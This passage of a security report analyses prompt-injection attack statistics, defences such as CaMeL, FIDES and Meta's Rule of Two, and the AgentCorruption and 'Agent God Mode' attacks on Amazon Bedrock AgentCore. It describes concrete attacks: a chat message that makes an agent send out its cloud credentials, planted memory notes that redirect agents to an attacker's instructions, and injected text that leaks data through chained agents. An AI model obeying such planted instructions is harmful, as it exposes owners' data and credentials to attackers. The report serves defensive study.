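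The same card contains much worse results from adaptive tests. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, this version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's resistance.

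An unrelated safeguard contributed to those results. When a filter detects dangerous cybersecurity content, Anthropic's software passes the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. All the successful attacks came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous injections away from Fable 5.1. In practice, an attacker faces the whole product, including the older model.

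The table gives results for one model, Claude Sonnet 5, without filters for prompt injection.

| Test | Attack | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, web pages | Original injection, one try | 2.05% | 2.05% of 1,024 |
| Chen and colleagues, web pages | Adaptive, up to 64 tries | – | 30.66% of 1,024 |
| Anthropic, browser | Written against an older model, 10 tries | 0.28% | 2 of 110 (1.8%) |
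| Anthropic, computer use | Shade, 200 tries | 2.25% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Anthropic, coding | Shade, 200 tries | 0.30% | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Anthropic, coding | Stronger Shade, 200 tries | 19.47% | 36 of 40 (90%) |

The last row suggests that a determined attacker would nearly always succeed against Sonnet 5, but a buyer who saw only the browser result would think the model almost immune.

Other developers have published less. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had disclosed only one robustness score for GPT-5.5. It was 0.963, down from 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking, where higher is better. Google and Meta gave no figure in their model cards. OpenAI's score came from known attacks on one kind of connection, so subtracting it from one does not give a number comparable with Anthropic's results from adaptive attacks. A company that publishes harsh tests of its own model can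 look worse than one that publishes an easy test or none.

Firms that sell defences benefit from high attack success rates, while model developers benefit from low ones. These interests do not make a result wrong, but a result that goes against its publisher's interest, such as Anthropic's coding figures, is more persuasive.

### What filters add

Chen and colleagues measured how often filters miss attacks and how often they flag harmless text, using pairs of web pages that were identical except for the injection. GPT-6 Astra, filtering the pages' HTML, caught about 97% of attacks but flagged 14.3% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of harmless pages but caught about 80% of attacks.

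When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If an agent read 10,000 pages, ten of which contained injections, GPT-6 Astra would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 1,430 false alarms. Opus 5.5 would catch eight and raise about 400. A small filter that the researchers trained would catch nearly all ten and raise about 135, at a hundredth of the cost or less. But its false-alarm rate rose from 1.35% to 7.40% when the pages were in another format. It may also do worse on unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers trained and tested it on pages from the same collection.

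A model can also follow an injection that it is able to detect. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that page as an attack when its only task was to look for one. This is a reason to run a separate check, even if it uses the same model. But these injections were not designed to fool the check, and an adaptive attacker would try to fool both the check and the model doing the task.

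Anthropic uses one kind of filter to inspect tool results before the model acts on them and another to block dangerous tool calls. In the coding test with the stronger version of Shade, the filter on tool results cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. Yet the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36, because the attacker still had 200 tries at each. With both filters on in the browser test, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The attacks in that test were written in advance against an older model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop an attacker who adapts to them. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successes in 110 would be compatible with attacks succeeding in nearly 3% of scenarios.

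Nguyen and colleagues found that, in a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, general-purpose safety filters reduced the success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%. Adding firmer security instructions to the prompt reduced it to 14.3%, but the effect on how well the agents did their work was uneven. The attacks did not adapt to these instructions, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken similar defences, so the 14.3% figure probably does not show how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

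### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A filter that stopped 90% of otherwise successful attacks would cut the success rate per attempt to 0.1% and the chance of at least one success to about 10%. The attacker would then need about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%.

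Attempts may not be independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If one task in 100 always fails under attack and the other 99 never do, the average attack success rate is 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts at every task would still break only one of them. Real results fall between this case and full independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. The formula for independent attempts therefore works fairly well for a few attempts but overstates the risk for many.

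An attacker who learns from failure, however, raises the total success rate. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the first attempt against GPT-5.5 succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. If all 64 attempts had been independent and equally good, the attacker would have succeeded on about 27% of tasks, but the actual figure was 65%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation predicts 73%, but the attacker succeeded on only 31%. GPT-5.5 therefore looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the first attempt but was much weaker over 64 attempts. A first-attempt rate can greatly underestimate or overestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

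Detection changes the sum because a failed attempt may cost the attacker the chance to try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good. The chance of a success before the block is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.168, or about 17%,

even if the attacker would otherwise never give up. If defenders caught 20% of failures, it would be about 5%. A filter is thus worth more when someone acts on its alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the attacker could continue for all 200 attempts however many of them the filter caught.

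Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point, but attackers can get around both obstacles. They can send each email from a new address, so that blocking one sender achieves little. Attacks also carry over between models. Chen and colleagues found that 284 of their 1,024 tasks fell to an attack on all seven models, although they developed the attacks separately for each model. An attacker who doesn't mind which company is hit can send the same email to a thousand of them. If they all use the same model, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together, so one good injection could work on many companies before anyone notices.

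### Whether better training is enough

The case for relying on model training is stronger than it was in 2025. Fixed attacks that once worked now mostly fail, and the best models also resist most newer ones. Companies already accept some errors from their staff and spam filters, and could reasonably accept a similar level from an agent. Training also protects every customer, including those who never change a setting. If Fable 5.1 resists nearly all attacks on requests it handles itself, fixing the fallback to an older model would remove much of the remaining problem.

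Progress has not been steady, though. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective against prompt injection than their predecessors. Attackers improve too. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. By September, the stronger version of Shade could break at least 36 of 40 coding scenarios on each of four newer Claude models. The later scenarios were probably harder, so this does not show that the models got worse, but it does show that resisting every attack in one test guarantees little. In a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan, which has a commercial interest in continued testing, 464 participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that more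 capable models were better at working together to find successful injections, which is another reason to expect attacks to keep succeeding.

Whether a given success rate is acceptable depends on the agent's blast radius. If an assistant receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 0.1% of attempts succeed, its owner should expect about one successful attack a year. That attack might cause a misleading summary if the assistant can search only product sheets, or the loss of the salary records if it has wider access. *AgentCanary* (2026) also notes that even moderate success rates add up as agents handle more interactions.

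The evidence supports using training as one layer of defence, and relying on it alone for agents that can do little harm. It does not support relying on training alone when an agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. No published test gives a reliable estimate of how often attacks on a particular company will succeed. This uncertainty is the main argument for designs such as CaMeL, whose developers assume that injections will sometimes mislead the model and therefore limit what a misled model can do.

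## CaMeL and limits on what a misled agent can do

In March 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a design for AI agents by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Florian Tramèr, one of the team, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at telling instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable". CaMeL therefore uses ordinary code to decide which actions to allow.

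### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes an assistant with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model processes outside text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a label, which the privileged model can use to have the summary displayed without receiving its text.

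This pattern protects the agent's control flow (which tools it calls and in what order) but not its data flow (the values passed to those tools). If the quarantined model looks up an email address, an attacker who misleads it can substitute a different one, and the agent will send the document there. CaMeL's designers pointed out this flaw in the original pattern, and Willison (2025) accepted it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

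CaMeL works in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent has read any outside content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from a piece of text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which can be made to return a particular type of answer, such as an email address.
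3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. These records are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a few lines of code that examine the tool, its inputs and their records, and then allow or deny the call.

Tracking where values come from is called provenance tracking. A value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions. It is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and if *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, the people allowed to read it are

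readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

which means only those who could read both.

### One request with a planted change of recipient

Suppose an employee types "Send Bob the document he asked for in yesterday's meeting notes", a request close to the designers' own example. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes    = get_meeting_notes("yesterday")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
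address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

People outside the company can edit the notes, and one of them has added a line giving a new address for Bob, which the attacker controls. The quarantined model believes the line and returns that address. The interpreter now holds these values:

| Value | Where it came from | Status |
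|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that outsiders can edit | Untrusted |
| `title` | The quarantined model's reading of `notes` | Untrusted |
| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `notes` | Untrusted |
| `document` | The company's files, selected by `title` | Untrusted choice of file, with its own list of permitted readers |

The planted line cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the notes. The program's last step sends an email, and the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee to approve it. The interpreter does this without having to recognise the line as an attack, so rewording the line 200 times would not help the attacker.

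The same policy would also block a legitimate request where the notes contain Bob's real address, because provenance shows where a value came from but not whether it is correct. A workable policy therefore needs an exception for known addresses, such as those in the company's directory. The agent can then send Bob the document without asking the employee, and the attacker's address still fails the check.

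Some attacks would still get through. The attacker could change the document's title instead of the address, so that Bob receives the wrong document. A second policy could allow a document to be sent only to people on its list of permitted readers. This would protect the salary spreadsheet, but not a draft contract that Bob is allowed to open and the employee did not mean to send. If the employee had asked only for a summary of the notes, the attacker could make it include a decision that nobody made. Policies on sending email would not apply, and the employee might act on the false summary. The designers accept that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

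A program that contains a choice gives the attacker another opening. An employee might ask the agent to pay an invoice if the notes show that the work is finished, and otherwise to send a reminder. A false line in the notes can then trigger the payment. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The attacker can choose which of the two actions the agent takes but cannot add a third.

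### Security and usefulness in tests

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office settings. The revised version of the designers' paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers have since tested CaMeL and found it just as secure but often much less useful.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's code to their own test and were presenting a rival defence, which completed 59 tasks and let four attacks through. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 of the 48 failures, the program did not do what the user wanted, which a better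 planning model might fix. In the other 26, a policy blocked a harmless action, which a better model alone may not fix.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies on and off, which helps separate their effect from that of the two-model design. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each run three times with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. With so few tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 points either way, but the drop was similar when another model replaced GPT-5.2. Across both models, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on. The policies thus added little measurable security and greatly reduced task completion. But most of AgentDojo's attacks try to make an agent take an extra action, which the fixed program already prevents, while the policies are meant to stop attacks like the change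 to Bob's address.

A score of zero on AgentDojo is no longer strong evidence of safety. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL on a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for groups of agents, but adaptive attacks on the same model have shown that this does not make it safe. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that the privileged model never receives the attacker's text, however it is worded.

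The two-model design itself makes agents less useful, though the loss seems to shrink as models improve. On another benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL also makes agents more expensive to run. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which used GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

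### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request, the tools and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The privileged model reads those descriptions when it writes the program, so an attacker who tampers with one can insert text directly into its input. CaMeL offers little protection against this attack.

Another gap is that when a program fails, CaMeL returns the error message to the privileged model so that it can try again, and that message may depend on outside text. CaMeL censors these messages, but *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that this has no formal guarantee. The agent in that paper tests its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on real data.

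A more serious problem arises when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one to search a database, one to send notifications and one to coordinate them. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the text as untrusted, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outside address.

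The researchers had switched CaMeL's policies off, but a rule about trusted recipients might not have helped, because the notification agent would have treated the address as its user's own. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and never with the fix. An organisation that connects several protected agents therefore cannot assume that the whole system is protected.

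### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a special interpreter and a policy for each risky tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), from October of that year, is a much simpler rule that a team can apply when it decides what to connect. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

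- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The request about Bob needs all three, because the agent reads notes that outsiders can edit, opens a company file and sends an email. The company could remove A by letting the agent read only notes that staff wrote. It could remove B by keeping the agent away from private files, but then the agent couldn't complete the request. It could also restrict C by letting the agent send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

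The last option gives almost the same result as CaMeL with an exception for known addresses. The two differ when the employee types in a new customer's address. CaMeL can allow the email because the address came from the user. Meta's rule applies to the whole session, regardless of who supplied the address, so someone would have to approve the email. But a team can check an agent against Meta's rule in a few minutes without changing how the agent plans.

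An agent may also switch between combinations partway through a session if the switch breaks the chain from untrusted input to private data to outside action. For example, it could research a supplier on the web without access to company files, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens those files.

Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but counts any change an agent can make, as well as communication. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with only that combination could send a false payment request from an employee's address. Meta has since revised the diagram. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege that prevents the worst outcomes of an injection, and acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information.

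### Tasks that do not fit a fixed program

Suppose the employee asks the agent to do whatever a customer's email requests. The privileged model cannot write a complete program for this, because the right steps depend on text it must not read. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who think security justifies limits of this kind. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

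The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for many things the screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to 17 such tasks. Output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, and the long plans accounted for most of it.

FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, is more flexible. Its planning model may choose to read untrusted text, but the software then treats everything in the model's context as untrusted and restricts its later actions. The agent can work out what the customer wants, but would need a person's approval to do anything consequential about it. This is close to the rule Willison and Bista discussed, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads.

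A narrower exception is to let untrusted text choose from a short list. An agent might sort incoming email into one of eight categories and put the category in the subject line of its reply. *The LLMbda Calculus* measures in bits how much influence this gives an attacker. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so eight categories allow at most three. The attacker can get an email misfiled but cannot write a sentence into the reply. This works well for sorting and routing, but cannot help with tasks that need a new address or a free choice of action.

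### Exceptions and human approval

When a policy blocks a useful action, the system usually asks the user whether to allow it. CaMeL's designers warn that people who are asked too often may start approving everything, which would let an attack past the policy.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that critics of designs like CaMeL make an unfair comparison. Tests usually count a task as failed if the protected agent needs any approval, but let the unprotected agent act freely. In practice, many unprotected agents already ask before every consequential action. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, therefore counted how many approvals an agent needed on the tasks it completed. On AgentDojo, tracking the origin of data cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 (90 requests might become 60, for example) with no loss of completed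 tasks. An agent that also knew the policies and planned around them cut it by a factor of up to 1.9.

This answers the complaint about usefulness well, but it only partly answers the worry about approvals. Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would approve each action, so they did not measure whether anyone would notice a bad one.

Their agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also covers any injection the user overlooks, and the agent could then follow the injected instructions without asking again. Endorsement suits a short message that the user will actually read, but not a long document or a web page with hidden text.

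### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, which its designers list among its main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that expects ordinary users to do this work. The work is considerable even in a small test such as AgentDojo, where Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 policies for the tools that can change something and another 46 functions whose results need labels.

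CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task, such as resolving or escalating every security ticket that an agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program against such rules before the program runs. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the seven to show what CaMeL's policies miss, so the result does not measure how common such problems are.

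Software suppliers could take over much of the work by shipping labels and policies with their tools. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that do this. With an optional setting, GitHub's connector labels text from public code repositories as untrusted, and text from private ones as trusted but confidential. GitHub's command-line assistant has an experimental mode that uses those labels to restrict what the agent does, but so far only for some of GitHub's own tools. Treating private repositories as trusted avoids many approvals, but it would let through an injection that an employee had copied into one from a customer's message.

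Google took some inspiration from CaMeL for its Chrome browser, where a separate model reviews each action the browsing agent proposes. According to Google, the reviewer sees only a description of the action, not the web page, and can veto the action. This keeps most of the attacker's text away from the reviewer, and no one has to write a policy for each tool. But the reviewer is a language model, so its veto is a judgement and does not offer the kind of guarantee that a fixed policy does.

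Microsoft also added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers must switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) acknowledges that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's output as trusted and public. This is an important weakness because an agent could then read a stranger's text through that tool without triggering any restriction. Developers are likely to forget some labels because connectors change quickly. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but every new connector would need extra approvals until someone labelled it.

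## How default permissions linked every agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running AI agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Customers write their agents' code, and AWS supplies much of what the agents need to run. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* contrasts AgentCore with no-code products that hide the infrastructure.

In 2026, two security research teams reported that AgentCore's default permissions let an attacker who controlled one agent reach the customer's other agents. Both reports describe demonstrations, not criminal attacks. The weakness was in the platforms layer, so an agent would have had these permissions even if its model never followed instructions planted in an email.

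### What the platform supplies

A customer's agent on AgentCore has several parts. Its code runs in an environment called the runtime. According to *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), each agent gets its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps its running code apart from other agents' code. The agent's program and files are packaged as a container image, which AWS keeps in a registry. A memory store holds past conversations and longer-term notes. A code interpreter is a sandbox, or closed-off environment, where the agent can run code. AWS can also store the agent's keys to outside services.

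An agent's execution role is the set of cloud permissions it runs with. Each permission names an action, such as reading a memory record, and the resources on which the agent may perform it. AWS checks the role each time the agent's code makes a request, but it does not check who persuaded the agent to make it. The role therefore determines what an attacker who controls the agent can reach within AWS, and running agents in separate virtual machines does not reduce that access. The separation may keep two agents from touching each other's running code, but they can still read each other's memory through AWS if their roles allow it.

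A permission can cover one named resource, such as a single memory store, or use a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for every resource of that type. With a wildcard, a developer can add a second memory store without updating the agent's permissions, but the agent can also access memory stores that belong to other agents.

### Agent God Mode

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied AgentCore's starter toolkit, a program that sets up an agent for a developer. One launch command creates the runtime, a memory store, a place to store the container image and an execution role. Unit 42 found that the toolkit used wildcards in this role's permissions, so the role covered resources across the customer's whole account. The researchers called this "Agent God Mode".

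The role let any agent read or alter any other agent's memory if it knew the memory store's identifier. These identifiers end in a random string and are hard to guess, but the role also let an agent download every container image in the account, including those of software unrelated to AgentCore. The researchers used one agent's role to download another agent's image and found the memory identifier in a file inside it. An attacker could then copy the second agent's conversations or plant false ones. The image would also give the attacker the agent's source code and any passwords a developer had left in it.

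An agent could gain new permissions through a code interpreter, which runs under its own role rather than that of the agent calling it. For example, if a finance agent's interpreter can read the payments database, a customer-service agent with no access to that database could read it by sending code to the interpreter. Unit 42 presents this as a risk that follows from the wildcard on interpreters. The agents' default role also let any agent call any other, so an attacker could send requests to an internal agent with more access. Mitigant, a cloud security company, concludes in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that these permissions together allowed any agent to compromise any other completely.

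This attack starts with an agent that the attacker already controls. Unit 42 had earlier found a way to escape the code interpreter's sandbox by hiding data in DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. That method does not explain how a stranger would first take over an agent.

### AgentCorruption

Zenity Labs, the research arm of the agent security company Zenity, demonstrated that step on 8 October 2026 with an attack it named AgentCorruption. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports that the attack was published alongside a talk at SecTor, a security conference in Toronto. A single chat message to a public agent was enough to obtain that agent's AWS credentials.

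Those credentials come from a metadata service inside the agent's virtual machine. The service gives the agent's code temporary credentials for its execution role, so developers do not have to store a permanent password in the code. This is normally good practice, but an agent's tools run in the same machine, and the model decides what requests to send them.

Cornelißen describes how Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch the contents of the metadata service and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack worked equally well with a tool for running commands. The researchers concluded that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". Another model might have refused the request, but the tests of repeated attempts on other agents give little reason to rely on a refusal.

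The credentials also worked outside AWS's platform, so the attacker could use them from an ordinary computer to send requests directly to AWS. Those requests bypassed the agent's model, instructions and filters, so only the execution role's permissions still limited the damage.

The default role that Zenity's researchers found overlapped heavily with the one in Unit 42's report. It covered AgentCore resources throughout the agent's AWS region, the group of data centres where it ran. The researchers could list the customer's agents and memory identifiers from log names, without first searching a container image. They could download the agents' images, call internal agents that were not publicly accessible, and read private conversations. They could also retrieve stored keys to outside services, which might extend the damage beyond AWS. An attacker who found a key to the company's customer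 database, for example, could try to get into it.

Zenity also reports gaining lasting control over other agents' behaviour by adding notes to their long-term memory. The notes told each agent to open a web address before every answer and follow the instructions there. The attacker controls that page and can change the instructions at any time. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but the notes remain, and employees keep talking to what looks like their usual assistant. Unlike the email attack on OpenClaw, this one writes directly to the memory store, so it never passes through an email filter or model that could stop it. A company recovering from such an attack would need to check its agents' memories as well as cancel the credentials.

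Some defences designed against planted text would not have stopped the first message. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, but the user of a public agent may be the attacker. Meta's Rule of Two could have helped, but only if the owner had counted the agent's credentials as access to sensitive systems.

Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reported other ways to reach an agent's credentials. Flaws in AgentCore's software development kit, the code library that developers build on, could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes and reach AWS credentials. Each flaw needs its own fix, but a role with narrow permissions limits the damage from any of them.

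### Ten agents, one of them public

Suppose an online shop runs ten agents in one AWS account and region. One answers customers' questions on the public website. The other nine are internal, including one for staff records and one that checks stock. Each agent has one memory store, one container image and one stored key to an outside service. An attacker sends the public agent a message and obtains its credentials. The table compares what the attacker can access with those credentials under four arrangements.

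| Permissions | Memory stores | Images | Stored keys | Other agents the attacker can call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role shared by all ten agents, covering everything they use | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Ten roles, each with wildcards | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Ten roles, each limited to its own agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten limited roles, but the public agent may call the stock agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

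Giving every agent its own role does not reduce what an attacker can reach if each role has the same wildcards. The number of stored items within reach falls from 30 to three only when each role's permissions are limited to its own agent's resources.

Agents often need to work together, so the shop might let the public agent ask the stock agent whether an item is available. The attacker could then send the stock agent any request, but would have to rely on its answers and could not open its memory or download its code. This connection might be a serious risk if the stock agent can also change prices. The shop could reduce the risk by giving the public agent a separate tool that only looks up stock levels.

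The default role also makes the internal agents nearly as exposed as the public one. Suppose that in a given year the public agent has a 10% chance of compromise and each of the nine internal agents has a 1% chance, all independent. With limited roles and no connections between agents, the staff records agent's data has a 1% chance of exposure. With wildcards, a compromise of any of the ten agents exposes it, and the chance is

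1 − 0.90 × 0.99⁹ = 0.178, or about 18%.

These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why putting a low-risk agent in the same account as a public one can be a mistake. Even if the public can't reach the staff records agent and its users are careful, most of its risk would still come from the website.

Even the limited role could still let an attacker read other customers' conversations or plant a note that affects them all. The role normally belongs to the agent, not to the customer chatting with it, and the public agent's memory may hold conversations with thousands of customers. To prevent such attacks, the shop would have to restrict access by customer as well as by agent, or keep less in the agent's memory.

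### What AWS changed, and when

The dates below come from Unit 42 and from Zenity's timeline, as Cornelißen gives it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports its findings to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can obtain credentials from the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS gives Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
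| 14 February 2026 | AWS allows only a stricter version of the metadata service, which all newly deployed agents use |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the default role is unchanged |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
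| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

About seven weeks after Zenity's first report, AWS moved to a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires a program to request a session token and present it before obtaining credentials. This stops a tool that can only open a web address, though a tool that can run any command might still meet the requirement. The change made credentials harder to steal but did not reduce what stolen credentials could access.

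AWS took much longer to narrow the default role. Zenity knows only that the change came between 22 June and 29 September, at least five months after Zenity reported the role and at least seven after Unit 42 reported its findings. By 29 September, the role no longer let an agent call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets, and AWS had tightened other permissions.

In the meantime, AWS had added a warning to its documentation that the toolkit's default roles are for development and testing, and that AWS does not recommend them for production (live use). Mitigant adds that users should now replace the starter toolkit with a newer command-line program.

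The change may not protect agents that companies set up before it. A role in a customer's account normally keeps its permissions until someone edits it, so a new default mainly protects new agents. Microsoft's customers didn't have to do anything after EchoLeak, but AgentCore customers need to find their older roles, replace the wildcards with named resources, and check that the agents still work.

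### Who should narrow the role

Under what cloud companies call shared responsibility, the provider protects the data centres and the underlying services, and the customer decides who and what may use the resources in its account. AWS treats execution roles as the customer's responsibility. It told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It recommends that customers write a custom role for each live agent. According to Cornelißen, an AWS spokesperson described what Zenity had found as "expected and documented behavior", and AWS does not consider it a vulnerability.

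AWS has a reasonable case. Only the customer knows whether the public agent should be able to call the stock agent, and a developer trying out a first agent wants it to run immediately. A wildcard permission exposes nothing else if that agent is the only thing in the account. A default that blocked too much might also lead frustrated developers to grant broad access by hand. A customer who had followed AWS's advice would have limited the damage from AgentCorruption to one agent.

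But the toolkit could have written a narrower role without knowing the customer's business. It had created the runtime, the memory store and the repository for the agent's image, so it could have limited the role to those and left the customer to add anything more. AWS's later changes suggest that a narrower default was practical. Developers also have little reason to revisit a broad role, because the agent works and shows no errors. The developer who built the test version may have moved to another project by the time the agent goes live.

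Documentation is a weak control for the same reason. AWS added its warning after Unit 42's report, so a company that had already deployed its agents might never have seen it. Mitigant points out that companies that missed the distinction between testing and production are exposed in practice. It is not established how many companies this affected, and Unit 42 gives no figure for live agents that used the default role. Zenity, Mitigant and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products and benefit from attention to such risks, but AWS itself acknowledged to Unit 42 that the role was too broad for live use.

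The fairest division of responsibility may be for the platform to supply a default that covers only the new agent, and for the customer to answer for every permission it adds. Customers would then see when a permission was missing, because the agent would fail without it. Under the old default, they had to find and remove excess permissions that caused no visible problem.

Customers would still have to repeat the work as their agents change. A post on AWS's security blog advises organisations to keep testing agents after deployment, including with simulated attacks, because model updates, new instructions and new tools can introduce problems. One useful test of an execution role is to assume an attacker already has its credentials and list everything those credentials give access to. The tester doesn't need to be skilled at writing prompt injections, and the result, unlike an attack success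 rate, doesn't depend on how persistent the attacker is.

### An identity for each agent
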